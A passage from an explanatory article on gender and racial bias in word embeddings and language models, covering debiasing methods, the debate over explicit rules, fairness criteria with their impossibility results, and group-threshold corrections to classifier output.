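Speer then scored 153 names from four ethnic groups and compared the variation between groups with the variation within them. The ratio was 13.0 with GloVe and 15.6 with word2vec. It fell to 3.8 with ConceptNet Numberbatch, an embedding Speer debiased with a method based on Bolukbasi and colleagues' work, while accuracy rose to 97 per cent. Some difference between the groups remained. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of debiasing, because Numberbatch also draws on other sources, which may have made its ratings of names more even.

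Google's Perspective API, a commercial tool for detecting toxic comments, behaved similarly. It rated "Hello, my name is Emily" 4 per cent likely to be toxic, and the same sentence with "Shaniqua" 21 per cent likely. Its developers blamed the way it handled words missing from its vocabulary, which included all the common white names but not names like "DeShawn".

### Corrections that carried over

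Several attempts to correct language models before fine-tuning have worked better than Steed and colleagues' did. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) added an intermediate training stage instead of subtracting a direction. They trained the model on one or more tasks with a penalty for biased results. They then discarded the part that made the final classification and fine-tuned the rest on a new task without the penalty. Their tasks involved hate speech, toxic comments, biographies and pronouns. They conclude that the approach is promising, though challenges remain.

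In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues used newer models and tasks closer to real decisions. They retrained three models on questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan, until the models gave "women" and "men" nearly equal probabilities. In Llama 3.1, the difference fell from 56 to 6 percentage points. They then fine-tuned the models to predict people's income, employment or credit risk. Gender differences were smaller than in uncorrected models in 23 of 27 comparisons, and accuracy did not change significantly.

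The correction removed almost all of the internal bias, but most of the unfairness in the predictions remained, and many of the gains were tiny. Llama predicted a high income more often for men than for women, and the correction reduced that difference only from 30.8 to 30.3 points. On the credit data, two of Llama's three measures of unfairness roughly doubled.

A correction can also act while the model is deciding. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a direction in the models' internal vectors that reflected a job candidate's expertise. Shifting the vectors along this direction changed how often the models chose to hire. This is good evidence that such representations affect decisions, although the direction represented expertise, not gender.

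In each of these successes, the researchers changed an association that the decision depended on. Arzaghi and colleagues corrected associations about money before asking for predictions about money. Speer's program scored names using the same pleasant and unpleasant associations that the debiasing had targeted, and strong debiasing worked on the biographies because it included the pronouns. It also helped if the program had little chance to relearn the association afterwards. Speer's program had no chance to relearn it, and the models in the hiring study made their decisions with the altered vectors in place.

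### Language models that take prompts

People now often use a language model by writing a prompt, without fine-tuning it. The biographies results might not apply here, since no second set of examples overwrites what the model learned earlier. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias after Prompting* with four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families. They measured how much more often a model picked an occupation when a sentence contained "he" than when it contained "she". They did this first from the probabilities the model gave to possible continuations, and then by asking a multiple-choice question. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model.

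The figure is so high partly because both measurements used the same sentences and nearly the same question. It also measures the pattern of bias across jobs, not its size. In the largest Llama model, average bias fell from 22 to 10 per cent when the researchers asked the question in a prompt, but the pattern remained.

The link looks much weaker for decisions about people. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, gave eight recent models Chilean surnames, some typical of the country's elite and some common. When the models guessed what kind of school or university a person had attended, most strongly associated the elite names with high status. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave high-status outcomes 62 more points out of 100 for elite names than for common ones. But when it scored otherwise identical applications for jobs, university places, fellowships and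 legal aid, the surname changed the average score by only 0.01 points.

Across the eight models, the strength of the association had a correlation of 0.20 with the effect on decisions. With so few models, this estimate is very imprecise, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The stronger evidence is that most of the models showed almost no effect. However, each application contained four kinds of relevant evidence, so the models could decide with little reliance on the surname. The results might differ for applications with less evidence.

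The newer work therefore qualifies the earlier conclusion without overturning it. Prompting doesn't erase a model's stereotypes, which tend to reappear when a question closely resembles the one used to measure them. But they still don't predict the model's decisions well when it has better evidence.

As with Google Translate's pronouns, turning a probability into a decision can magnify a small bias. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) tested six models designed to choose between fixed options so that other software can act on the top answer. One of them, clef-flash, was asked whether a girl or a boy had written phrases that contained no clue. It gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59, but "girl" made up 89 per cent of its top answers that named either gender. A correction that lowered the probability from 0.59 to 0.52 would look like a large improvement but might leave most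 of those answers unchanged.

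## Why did Caliskan and colleagues prefer rules of conduct to debiased vectors?

Caliskan and colleagues preferred rules because they thought no general procedure could separate the prejudice in a word embedding from everything else it had learned. They made this case most fully in their August 2016 preprint. In the version published in *Science* the following April, they still recommended explicit rules but left out most of the argument against debiasing. That argument gives good reasons not to correct one table of vectors for every purpose, but it doesn't establish that debiasing fails, and rules have some of the same problems.

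### Three reasons against a general correction

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a 2016 preprint by Caliskan (then publishing as Caliskan-Islam), Bryson and Narayanan, starts from the claim that "Bias is identical to meaning", using "bias" in a wide sense that includes the pleasantness of flowers. An embedding absorbs gender stereotypes along with all the other associations in its text, not in a separate part that an engineer could delete. Some of these associations are prejudices only because of their consequences in a particular society.

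The news embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues debiased for gender, for example, also had a racial bias, which they left to future work to correct. "Lawyer" and "legislator" were among the occupations closest to "whites", while "butler" and "footballer" were among those closest to "minorities".

The second reason was that ideas of what counts as prejudice change over time and differ between cultures. People attach more stigma to mental illness than to physical illness, and the researchers had found a matching pattern in the embedding. They asked whether this was a prejudice and who decides whether to correct it.

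Their third reason was that an association can be harmful in one task and necessary in another. A program that judges job applicants should not associate nursing with women. But for a historian trying to infer from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work, such stereotypes are "exactly the information we would wish to utilize". Caliskan and colleagues wrote that "eliminating bias is eliminating information; eliminating prejudice takes more thought", and so concluded that each application needs its own remedy.

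### Awareness and blindness

Under the heading "Awareness is better than blindness", Caliskan-Islam and colleagues described an AI system as perception followed by action. Debiasing alters the perception, so the system no longer represents the fact that most nurses are women. They wanted the system to keep that information and follow a rule about how to use it. They called debiasing "fairness through blindness" and warned that prejudice can return through proxies, though they acknowledged that Bolukbasi and colleagues had considered indirect bias.

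Caliskan and colleagues modelled their approach on human behaviour. They cited a 2016 laboratory study in which people's IAT scores did not predict how cooperatively they behaved. People can also learn a rule such as "prejudice is bad" from hearing it once. Children may absorb stereotypes along with their language, but adults also teach them how to treat others, and an embedding gets no such teaching.

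A word embedding also can't learn from its training text that a bias is wrong. A commenter on *Language necessarily contains human biases*, Narayanan's August 2016 blog post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, pointed out that a text ranting about the association between men and programming would probably strengthen it. Training doesn't take the writer's opinion into account, so somebody has to supply the norm separately.

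Bryson (2017) gave a working example in a blog post. A phone suggests the next word from statistics about which words people usually type in sequence, but it will never help to finish some words, even though people use them. The developers have blocked those words because a wrong guess would be socially unacceptable.

The preprint contained no design for anything more ambitious. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues admitted that their approach "doesn't lend itself to a straightforward algorithmic formulation" and called for a long research programme involving cognitive scientists and ethicists. For now, they suggested training on text with as little prejudice as possible. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument, because selecting the text also changes what a system learns about the world.

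### What the *Science* article kept

In his blog post, Narayanan wrote that debiasing "necessarily harms meaning". Hal Daumé III objected in the comments that maleness is correlated with the word "doctor" but isn't part of what the word means. If the researchers defined meaning broadly enough to include such correlations, he argued, "bias is meaning" would be true by definition and they could hardly claim to have shown it. Bryson conceded that "maybe it's going too far to say that all bias is meaning", but still held that a word's meaning consists of people's expectations about its use.

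By April 2017, Caliskan and colleagues had dropped the word "necessarily" from their title and no longer equated bias with meaning in the main text. They now described the work of Bolukbasi's team as complementary to their own. They noted only that WEAT does not require an algebraic formula, which may not exist for every kind of bias.

Caliskan and colleagues still recommended "the explicit characterization of acceptable behavior", and named two ways to do this, though they did not build or test either. One was to impose mathematical definitions of non-discrimination on decisions, for instance by requiring a hiring program to select similar shares of men and women. This was a shift from August, when Narayanan had argued against "formulating ethics as just another technical constraint". The other was a modular system, in which one part learns statistical regularities and another holds explicit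 rules of appropriate conduct.

Bryson later called the *Science* article "way better and more accurate" than the preprint and wrote that the authors were "slightly mortified by bits of" the earlier version. She didn't say which bits, so her remark can't count as a retraction of the case against debiasing. Narayanan, at least, still made that case in a University of Bath press release about the *Science* article, where he recommended treating biases as part of the language "rather than trying to sanitize or eliminate them".

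### Neutrality as the default

Bolukbasi and colleagues published their preprint a month before Caliskan and colleagues did, and it already answered a similar objection. A critic might say that if embeddings merely reflect society, people should debias society instead. Bolukbasi's team replied that less biased computer systems could help a little with that, and that machine learning should at least not amplify stereotypes. They accepted that the original vectors might suit special cases where the statistics were useful, but because of the risk of amplification, they advised engineers to "err on the side of neutrality".

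The two teams therefore agreed that some tasks need the biased vectors. They disagreed about what an engineer should do by default, which matters a good deal if most engineers never look into the question. Schmidt (2016), a historian who had published a simpler debiasing method the year before, pressed this point in *Language is biased. What should engineers do?* Schmidt thought that engineers didn't need a professional ethicist to see that a job-recommendation program needs debiasing, and that telling them to consult one before changing an embedding would in practice mean telling them to do nothing. Schmidt thought the preprint could also be read as advice to debias vectors when using them but not when distributing them, but doubted that many people would then bother.

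Bryson had raised a different worry in July 2016, after reading about the work of Bolukbasi's team. People learn language from examples, so programs that write with altered word meanings might gradually change how people talk and even think. Newspaper editors, textbook publishers and bodies such as the Académie française have long influenced language deliberately. Bryson asked whether technology companies should now set the norms, and whether the law would regulate them. She described debiasing as "injected subliminal cultural change" and preferred to give people measurements of bias so they could decide for themselves what to change.

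The question is fair, but it applies to rules as well. A company chooses which words a phone will not complete, and the phone's owner may never see the list. Bryson answered in the University of Bath release that explicit programming can let everyone see which rules a system follows. That supports publishing the rules. Bolukbasi and colleagues published their method and their basic list of gender-specific words, so debiasing can be just as open.

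### Costs or failure?

The example of the historian shows that debiasing can destroy useful information. This creates a conflict only if everyone has to use the same copy of the embedding. An embedding is a file, so an employer can correct one copy without changing the historian's.

The argument from meaning is weaker. If every association is part of a word's meaning, any change to the vector alters the meaning, but we can't infer from this how much worse a program will perform. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' tests of word similarity and analogies, debiasing barely changed the scores. Those tests would not have detected the loss of facts about who does which job, so they don't prove that debiasing is harmless. The later finding that debiased words still cluster by gender, which shows that bias remains, is better evidence against the method than anything in the preprint, but it doesn't measure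 how much meaning the method removes.

*The Bias Dilemma* (Deery and Bailey, 2022) offers a more careful version of the argument. Deery and Bailey distinguish descriptive accuracy from normative correctness, which means reflecting the world as it ought to be. An embedding that puts "woman" near "homemaker" accurately reflects how people write, though nothing in the meaning of "woman" implies keeping house. To show why such accuracy is useful, they imagine a camera called the iBlur, which blurs whatever is morally objectionable in a scene. It would blur a man robbing a shop, and the police would have no picture of his face. They conclude that engineers should usually leave the model uncorrected and control the harm in its output, though they accept that such a model may spread its biases.

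Their example of such control in human life is the orchestra that auditions violinists behind a screen. It fits their case badly because the screen hides the player's sex from the judges but leaves them free to act as they like, which is fairness through blindness. Blindness can evidently be sensible when the information that remains, such as the sound of a violin, reveals little about the hidden trait.

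The comparison with people is also less encouraging than the preprint made it seem. Racial discrimination in hiring was already illegal when the employers in the résumé experiment called back fewer applicants with black names. People can follow a norm that conflicts with their own associations, but the experiment suggests they don't do so reliably. A program might apply a rule more consistently than a person, if someone can write the rule.

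### Proxies and the trouble with writing rules

In *Algorithmic Bias*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson explains why forbidding a program to use a trait achieves so little. Johnson imagines a program that predicts whether people are good with computers, using data on the ages and abilities of a set of people. For each new person, it finds the five people in the set closest in age and applies the label most of them have. If most of the older people in the set are bad with computers, the program will label a new older person as bad with them too, although nobody has written a rule about the elderly.

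An engineer who notices this might delete everyone's age. But if the data also records how much people trust Fox News, whose median viewer is 65, the program can sort people by that and reach much the same results. Johnson calls this the Proxy Problem. It supports the preprint's argument against blindness, but counts equally against a simple rule of conduct such as "do not consider age".

A stricter rule could forbid the proxies too. Johnson's example is a philosophy department that removes names from job applications and relies on publications instead. Women make up about 25 per cent of philosophy faculty but write only roughly 14 to 16 per cent of the papers in philosophy journals, so relying on publications still puts them at a disadvantage. If the department ignores publications, it gives up what looks like a reasonable measure of merit. Johnson adds that the standards of merit developed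 under unequal conditions, so what counts as an accurate judgement is partly in dispute. Johnson concludes that the problem has "no purely algorithmic solution".

It is also not obvious which features a rule against proxies should cover. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, compares several definitions using two cases. In one, an insurer is barred from using genetic information, but its program uses customers' membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. In the other, a bank's program has no data on race but uses postcodes to predict who will repay a loan, and so turns away a disproportionate number of black and Latino borrowers.

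On a statistical definition, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait. Membership of the support group is a proxy in this sense, but postcodes aren't, because they also reflect income and wealth and would still help to predict repayment among people of the same race. A historical definition requires that past discrimination explain the correlation. It covers the postcodes but probably not the support group, which people would join even in a society that had always treated them fairly. Under American constitutional law, the test is intention instead. A program has no intentions, so only those of the people behind it could count. Hellman argues that nobody can choose between such definitions without first deciding what discrimination is and why the law protects certain traits.

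The objection that prejudice is hard to specify therefore applies to rules too. Rules look easy to write for the phone keyboard because the offence is a particular word. They are harder to write for hiring, where rejecting one female applicant may be fair and discrimination often shows only when someone compares many decisions. A rule can also be too broad for its task. Deery and Bailey point out that speech-recognition software has to transcribe a sexist sentence exactly as spoken, so a ban on sexist output would stop it from doing its job.

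A rule can also be too narrow. In 2018 Google began offering both "he" and "she" when users translated a Turkish sentence such as "O bir doktor". But Deery and Bailey found that, given the Turkish for "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse", the translator still rendered the second sentence as "She is a nurse".

Rules require a narrower decision and are easier to revise. A bank has to decide what is acceptable in lending, rather than which of the many associations in a language are prejudices. If its view changes, it can replace the rule without retraining every program built on the vectors.

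Johnson is sympathetic to a bolder rule, which would let a program use race openly to offset the effect of proxies. This is close to what Caliskan-Islam and colleagues meant by awareness. They cited affirmative action in college admissions as a case where society lets fairness override predictive accuracy. But in 2023 the US Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions. Universities now have to ask whether they may favour applicants who are the first in their family to attend college, if part of the aim is racial diversity. Hellman notes that the answer may depend on whether being a first-generation student then counts as a proxy for race.

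## Can rules added to a classifier's output correct its bias?

Rules added to a classifier's output can correct some kinds of bias, and they work more directly than changes to the word vectors. If a program recognises a smaller share of female surgeons than of male ones, an engineer can lower the threshold for women until the two rates match. In a comparison of 11,000 models, rules of this kind did at least as well as more elaborate methods. But a rule equalises only the quantity it was written for. When the share of people who truly qualify differs between groups, no useful rule can equalise every measure of fairness people might use. A rule also can't add information to a poor score or correct the labels the program learned from.

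### Three meanings of equal treatment

Suppose a program screens 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 60 qualified applicants in group A and 30 in group B. The program selects 80 per cent of the qualified applicants (the true positive rate) and 20 per cent of the unqualified ones (the false positive rate) in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
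| Qualified and selected | 48 | 24 |
| Unqualified and selected | 8 | 14 |
| All selected | 56 | 38 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 86% | 63% |

Demographic parity requires the program to select the same share of each group. This program fails, with 56 against 38. The ratio between the two figures, 0.68, is also below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold for hiring.

Equalised odds requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in each group, and the program meets this requirement here. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

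Equal precision requires that people selected from each group be equally likely to be qualified. The program fails this test too, since 86 per cent of those it selects from one group are qualified, compared with 63 per cent from the other.

People can reasonably want any of these. Equalised odds gives a qualified person the same chance of being selected in either group. Equal precision means that selected applicants are equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they come from. Without it, an interviewer who knew the figures would have reason to trust selected applicants from group B less.

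Demographic parity is the most disputed of these rules. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a program could satisfy it by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages matched. Demographic parity also forbids a perfect program, which would select 60 people from group A and 30 from group B. This second objection depends on trusting the labels. Someone who thinks past discrimination produced the figures of 60 and 30 may not accept that a program reproducing them is perfect.

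### A separate threshold for each group

Hardt and his co-authors proposed a way to satisfy equalised odds or equal opportunity without retraining the program that scores people. They start with records of people's scores, groups and true outcomes. For each group, they calculate the true and false positive rates at every possible threshold.

Equal opportunity is then fairly easy to achieve. If a threshold of 0.60 identifies 80 per cent of the qualified people in group A but only 65 per cent in group B, lowering group B's threshold to 0.52 might raise its rate to 80 per cent. Each target rate has its own pair of thresholds, and the method chooses the pair that minimizes the loss from errors.

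Equalised odds is harder, because one threshold per group has to match two rates at once. Suppose that the best the score can do for group B is the 80 and 20 per cent of the example, but that it is more accurate for group A, where one threshold would select 85 per cent of the qualified and 20 per cent of the unqualified. No single threshold for group A may give exactly 80 and 20. The solution is to use two thresholds and some chance:

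- Above the higher threshold are 75 per cent of group A's qualified applicants and 5 per cent of its unqualified ones. The program selects them all.
- Between the two thresholds are another 20 per cent of the qualified and 60 per cent of the unqualified. The program selects each of them with a probability of 25 per cent.
- The program rejects everyone below the lower threshold.

This selects 75 + 5 = 80 per cent of the qualified and 5 + 15 = 20 per cent of the unqualified, as in group B.

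The program now turns away some qualified people in group A whom it could have recognised, and nobody in group B gains. If the score were no better than chance for one group, equalised odds would make decisions about the other group no better than chance too. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a company that loses money through its poor predictions for a small group has a reason to improve them and, unlike the group, is able to. But the qualified people whom the company turns away also lose out.

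They estimated the cost to a lender from a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months, and assumed that lending was profitable to anyone with at least an 82 per cent chance of not defaulting. The most profitable policy set a separate threshold for each racial group with no regard for fairness. The other policies earned the following shares of its profit:

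| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among people who would not have defaulted, black people were much less likely than white or Asian people to qualify for a loan when one threshold applied to everyone. Demographic parity reversed this pattern. These are calculations from past scores, not a real lender's accounts, and the costs depend on the assumed 82 per cent.

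The same paper also shows that no test based only on scores, groups and outcomes can tell whether a feature is a proxy for group membership or a legitimate reason for a decision. It describes two imaginary lenders. One uses a feature such as the language spoken at home, which helps to predict repayment only because it reveals the applicant's group. The other uses wealth, which affects repayment directly but also differs between the groups. Most people would judge the two lenders differently, yet with suitably chosen numbers, the statistical relationship between scores, groups and outcomes is exactly the same in both cases. Hardt and colleagues therefore don't treat the result of such a test as proof of fairness or unfairness, though they do treat a failed test as a reason to investigate.

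### Why no rule can satisfy every criterion

No cleverer choice of thresholds would make the program in the example pass all three tests. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a formula that shows why:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

Here p is the group's base rate, PPV is the precision, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The formula comes from equating two ways of counting the unqualified people who are selected, so it holds for any classifier. For group A, it gives a false positive rate of 1.5 × 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.20, as expected.

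Suppose an engineer wants group B to have the same precision as group A, as well as the same true positive rate. Group B's base rate of 30 per cent makes the first factor 0.43 instead of 1.5, so its false positive rate has to be 0.43 × 1/6 × 0.8, or about 0.06. The program would select 4 unqualified people from group B instead of 14. Unqualified applicants from group A would then be three and a half times as likely to be selected as those from group B, which violates equalised odds.

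Equal precision and equalised odds are therefore incompatible whenever base rates differ, with one useful exception. If the program never selects an unqualified person, its precision is 1 and its false positive rate is zero in every group, whatever the base rate. A program that selected exactly half of the qualified people in each group and nobody else would satisfy both criteria.

Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova found support for both claims in data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County. The recorded rate of reoffending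 was 51 per cent among the black defendants and 39 per cent among the white ones, so a score whose high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups was bound to have unequal error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores, before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions:

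1. The scores are calibrated within each group, so that of the people in either group who score 0.7, 70 per cent are qualified.
2. Qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
3. Unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. The main step of the proof is short. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x that of unqualified people. Calibration means that the scores in each group add up to the number of qualified people in it. In the example, this gives

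60y + 40x = 60 for group A

30y + 70x = 30 for group B

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If both groups had 60 qualified members, the two equations would be the same and would have many other solutions.

Chouldechova's exception doesn't hold here, because calibration also applies to the people who are rejected. If a program selects half of the qualified people in each group and nobody else, a rejected person is more likely to be qualified in group A (30 of 70) than in group B (15 of 85).

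*The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) argues that practitioners are often content with approximate equality, so exact equality may be unnecessary. Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) makes the trade-off easier to calculate. The combined departures from the three conditions must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the average error of the scores. In the example the base rates differ by 0.3, so if the scores were wrong by 0.2 on average, the departures would have to add up to at least 0.06. A given score may do much worse than this minimum. Still, the conflict is mild when the base rates are close or the predictions are good, and severe when neither is true.

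The best kind of rule also depends on the criterion. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) summarises proofs that for demographic parity or equal true positive rates, the best rule is always a threshold for each group. For equal precision, the best rule is sometimes an upper limit, where the program selects people who score below it and rejects the highest scorers. This would lower the precision in group A, but few applicants would consider it fair.

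### Holding a model to its training data

A more modest goal is to stop a program from exaggerating the stereotypes in its data. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied programs that label photographs, including one that named the activity in a picture and the person doing it. In its training pictures, 33 per cent of the cooks were men. After training, the program labelled only 16 per cent of the cooks in new pictures as men.

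Zhao and colleagues added what they call corpus-level constraints, which apply to a whole collection of predictions at once. For each activity, they required that

b − 0.05 ≤ men / (men + women) ≤ b + 0.05

where b is the share of men in the training pictures for that activity. The program first labels every picture as usual. A second program then checks the ratios. Wherever a ratio is out of bounds, it slightly lowers the scores for labels that include the over-represented gender with that activity, and the pictures are scored again, for up to 100 rounds. The model itself does not change. This comes close to the modular design that Caliskan and colleagues had proposed.

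Zhao and colleagues measured amplification as how much further the predictions leaned towards a gender than the training data did. For activities, the constraints cut average amplification from 4.2 to 2.5 percentage points, a reduction of 40.5 per cent. For a second program, which named objects in pictures of people, the constraints cut the average from 4.0 to 2.1 points, a reduction of 47.5 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 24.14 to 24.01 per cent on the first task and from 45.40 to 45.38 per cent on the second.

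About half or more of the amplification remained in both tasks. Of the 212 activities, 102 were still out of bounds, down from 149. The share of men among the cooks rose only from 16 to 20 per cent. One probable reason is that the correction treats all pictures alike, whereas some of the bias comes from what the pictures show. The method also uses the training data as its standard, so a program that labelled two-thirds of cooks as women would count as fully corrected. And it needs a large batch of pictures, since a single picture has no gender ratio.

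### Simple thresholds against elaborate methods

Because group thresholds are so simple, many researchers assumed they could do better by changing the training data or procedure. Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested this assumption in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, which makes the strongest case for corrective rules. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from the US Census Bureau's annual survey, to predict outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance. On each of the main datasets, they compared 20 methods, including ordinary models and models trained with a fairness correction, using 50 settings for each.

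Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons of fairness methods had two flaws. First, researchers usually required group-specific thresholds to equalise error rates exactly, while allowing other methods some slack. Cruz and Hardt allowed every method the same slack. Second, a fairness method might look good only because its underlying model made better predictions to begin with. To address this, they invented "unprocessing", which takes a model trained for fairness and gives each group whatever threshold makes the predictions most accurate, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the model's underlying score is, so researchers can compare all the scores on the same terms.

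They then took the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted its group thresholds to reach different levels of equality. At every level, on every dataset, the adjusted model matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error.

This result is impressive, but it has limits. The study covered only error rates, so it doesn't show which method is best for demographic parity or equal precision. It also used only tables of facts about people, and a model's scores may be further from the best possible on text or images. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate score came from a model trained with a fairness method, so such training can still be useful, apparently because it sometimes produces better predictions. Hardt also co-invented the threshold method, so he had a stake in the result, but the code and detailed results are public.

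Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) provide independent support for correcting a classifier's output in *Where to Intervene?*. They trained classifiers on artificial records that a program had generated with random noise added to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Such noise can make predictions less fair. Correcting the output tended to balance fairness and accuracy more stably than corrections before or during training. Reweighting the training records also improved fairness reliably, but often measurably reduced performance.

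*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives a theoretical case in which thresholds fail badly. Suppose that half of all applicants are qualified, that an applicant's group predicts who is qualified with 95 per cent accuracy, and that a test predicts it with 90 per cent accuracy. Among equally qualified people, the test results don't depend on the group. When the group and the test disagree, the group is more often right, so the most accurate yes-or-no program ignores the test and uses only the group. A rule added afterwards can use only the program's answer and the applicant's group, which carry the same information. It can satisfy equalised odds only by ignoring both, which lowers its accuracy to 50 per cent. A program that used only the test would have satisfied equalised odds with 90 per cent accuracy.

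The failure occurs because the yes-or-no answer doesn't preserve the test result. If the program gave probabilities instead, an applicant from the favoured group would score about 0.99 after passing the test and 0.68 after failing it, and one from the other group 0.32 and 0.01. A threshold of 0.8 for the favoured group and 0.2 for the other would then recover the test result exactly. This agrees with a theorem in the 2016 paper that the best fair classifier can always be built from group membership and the best possible probability estimates. But Woodworth and colleagues also show that if engineers restrict a model to a few features, it may not use the test at all, and then even a probability score can't be corrected.

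Cruz and Hardt reply that such counterexamples did not arise in their real datasets, probably because modern methods for tabular data give nearly the best possible probabilities. Both sides can be right, because thresholds work well with a good probability score but are unreliable when an engineer has only yes-or-no answers or a heavily simplified model.

### Knowing who belongs to which group

A program can use group thresholds only if it has data on each person's group when it makes the decision. Many organisations don't collect this information, and using it openly may be illegal. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives the best alternative, adjusting each person's threshold according to the probabilities that they belong to particular groups. An applicant who is probably in group B gets most of group B's adjustment, and one whose group is uncertain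 gets an adjustment between those of the possible groups.

Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, applied this idea to language models whose internal numbers outsiders can't inspect. They asked the model to estimate the answer and the person's group, such as the occupation and gender of someone described in a biography. They then trained a small classifier on those estimates to make decisions that meet a chosen fairness criterion. On five datasets, using GPT-4o and three models with public weights, the method achieved good combinations of fairness and accuracy. When few labelled examples were available, it outperformed fair classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors.

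The method still needs training examples whose groups are known. It also relies on proxies, so someone whose biography gives a misleading impression of their group will get the wrong adjustment. Debiasing the vectors would remove the information this correction uses.

### When the numbers match but the decisions get worse

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a widely used program for setting group thresholds in eight evaluations, from bar exams to farm loans. With demographic parity as the goal, the thresholds narrowed the gap between groups in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 percentage points. They widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5 points, though the largest of these widened gaps was only 3.1 points.

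Most of the failures with large gaps came from how Narla had measured and fitted the thresholds. Four of the five disappeared when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. One dataset had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so one or two decisions could determine the size of the gap. The fifth failure involved a type of model that nearly memorises its training data. Thresholds chosen on that data worked poorly for new people, and choosing them on separate data solved the problem.

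Small samples limit how well any rule of this kind can work. In the worked example, the true positive rate for group B depends on 30 qualified people, so chance alone could easily move it by 7 points in either direction. Woodworth and colleagues point out that no finite sample can guarantee exactly equal rates in the whole population.

A rule can achieve its target in an unhelpful way. One of Narla's models predicted which borrowers would default, and it flagged people in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. After the correction the ratio was 0.97, or nearly equal. But the model now flagged about 40 per cent of borrowers in every income quarter, up from under 4 per cent, so poorer borrowers would be refused loans more often than before. Only 20 per cent of borrowers actually defaulted. The fairness rule may not account for the whole increase, because the new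 thresholds, unlike the original ones, were also chosen to give equal weight to catching defaulters and clearing everyone else.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026) raises a similar problem with programs that schools buy to identify students who need help. A correction that achieves equality by flagging many more students is of little use to a school that has no extra staff to help them.

### Poor scores and biased labels

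A threshold can only separate people by their scores. If a program scores qualified and unqualified members of group B almost alike, lowering the group's threshold lets in both. The true positive rate rises as intended, but precision falls, and the group may get a reputation for disappointing employers. Hardt and colleagues advise engineers to look for better data and more informative features first, and to add the rule only when they can't improve the score further.

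Biased labels are harder to detect because every criterion except demographic parity relies on the labels being correct. Suppose that group B has 45 qualified people, but past managers overlooked 15 of them, so the records show 30. A program that satisfies equalised odds on these records selects 24 of the 30. If it selects the other 15 at the same rate as people who are unqualified, it picks only 3 of them. Its actual true positive rate in group B is then 27 out of 45, or 60 per cent, but an audit based on the records would show 80 per cent, the same as in group A.

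An experiment with images supports the same conclusion. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) deliberately corrupted the labels for one group of pictures and found that penalties for unequal outputs failed to close the resulting gap in accuracy. A method that kept the group information and had the model treat every picture as if it came from the group with clean labels reduced the gap from 21.0 to 8.9 per cent. This method works only if someone can identify which labels are clean. In hiring, where the labels may be past decisions by prejudiced managers, there may be no group with clean labels.

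## Do explicit rules correct bias in today's language models?

Explicit rules correct much of the bias in today's language models when a question is openly about race or gender. They are less reliable when the only cue is a dialect or an ambiguous word, or when a hiring task includes the details a real employer would supply. The direction of the bias has also changed. In tests of interview decisions, most models released since 2024 have favoured black and female candidates, if they favoured anyone.

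Current models come close to the modular system that Caliskan and colleagues proposed in 2017. After a model has learned from text, developers put it through alignment training. This usually includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Through alignment training, models learn to reject openly racist statements. Users can add further rules in the prompt.

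But that proposal put the rules in a separate component, whereas alignment training adjusts the same numbers that store the associations. Nobody can read the resulting rules or look up when they apply. An instruction in a prompt is easy to read, but the model may not follow it.

### Testing associations with a prompt

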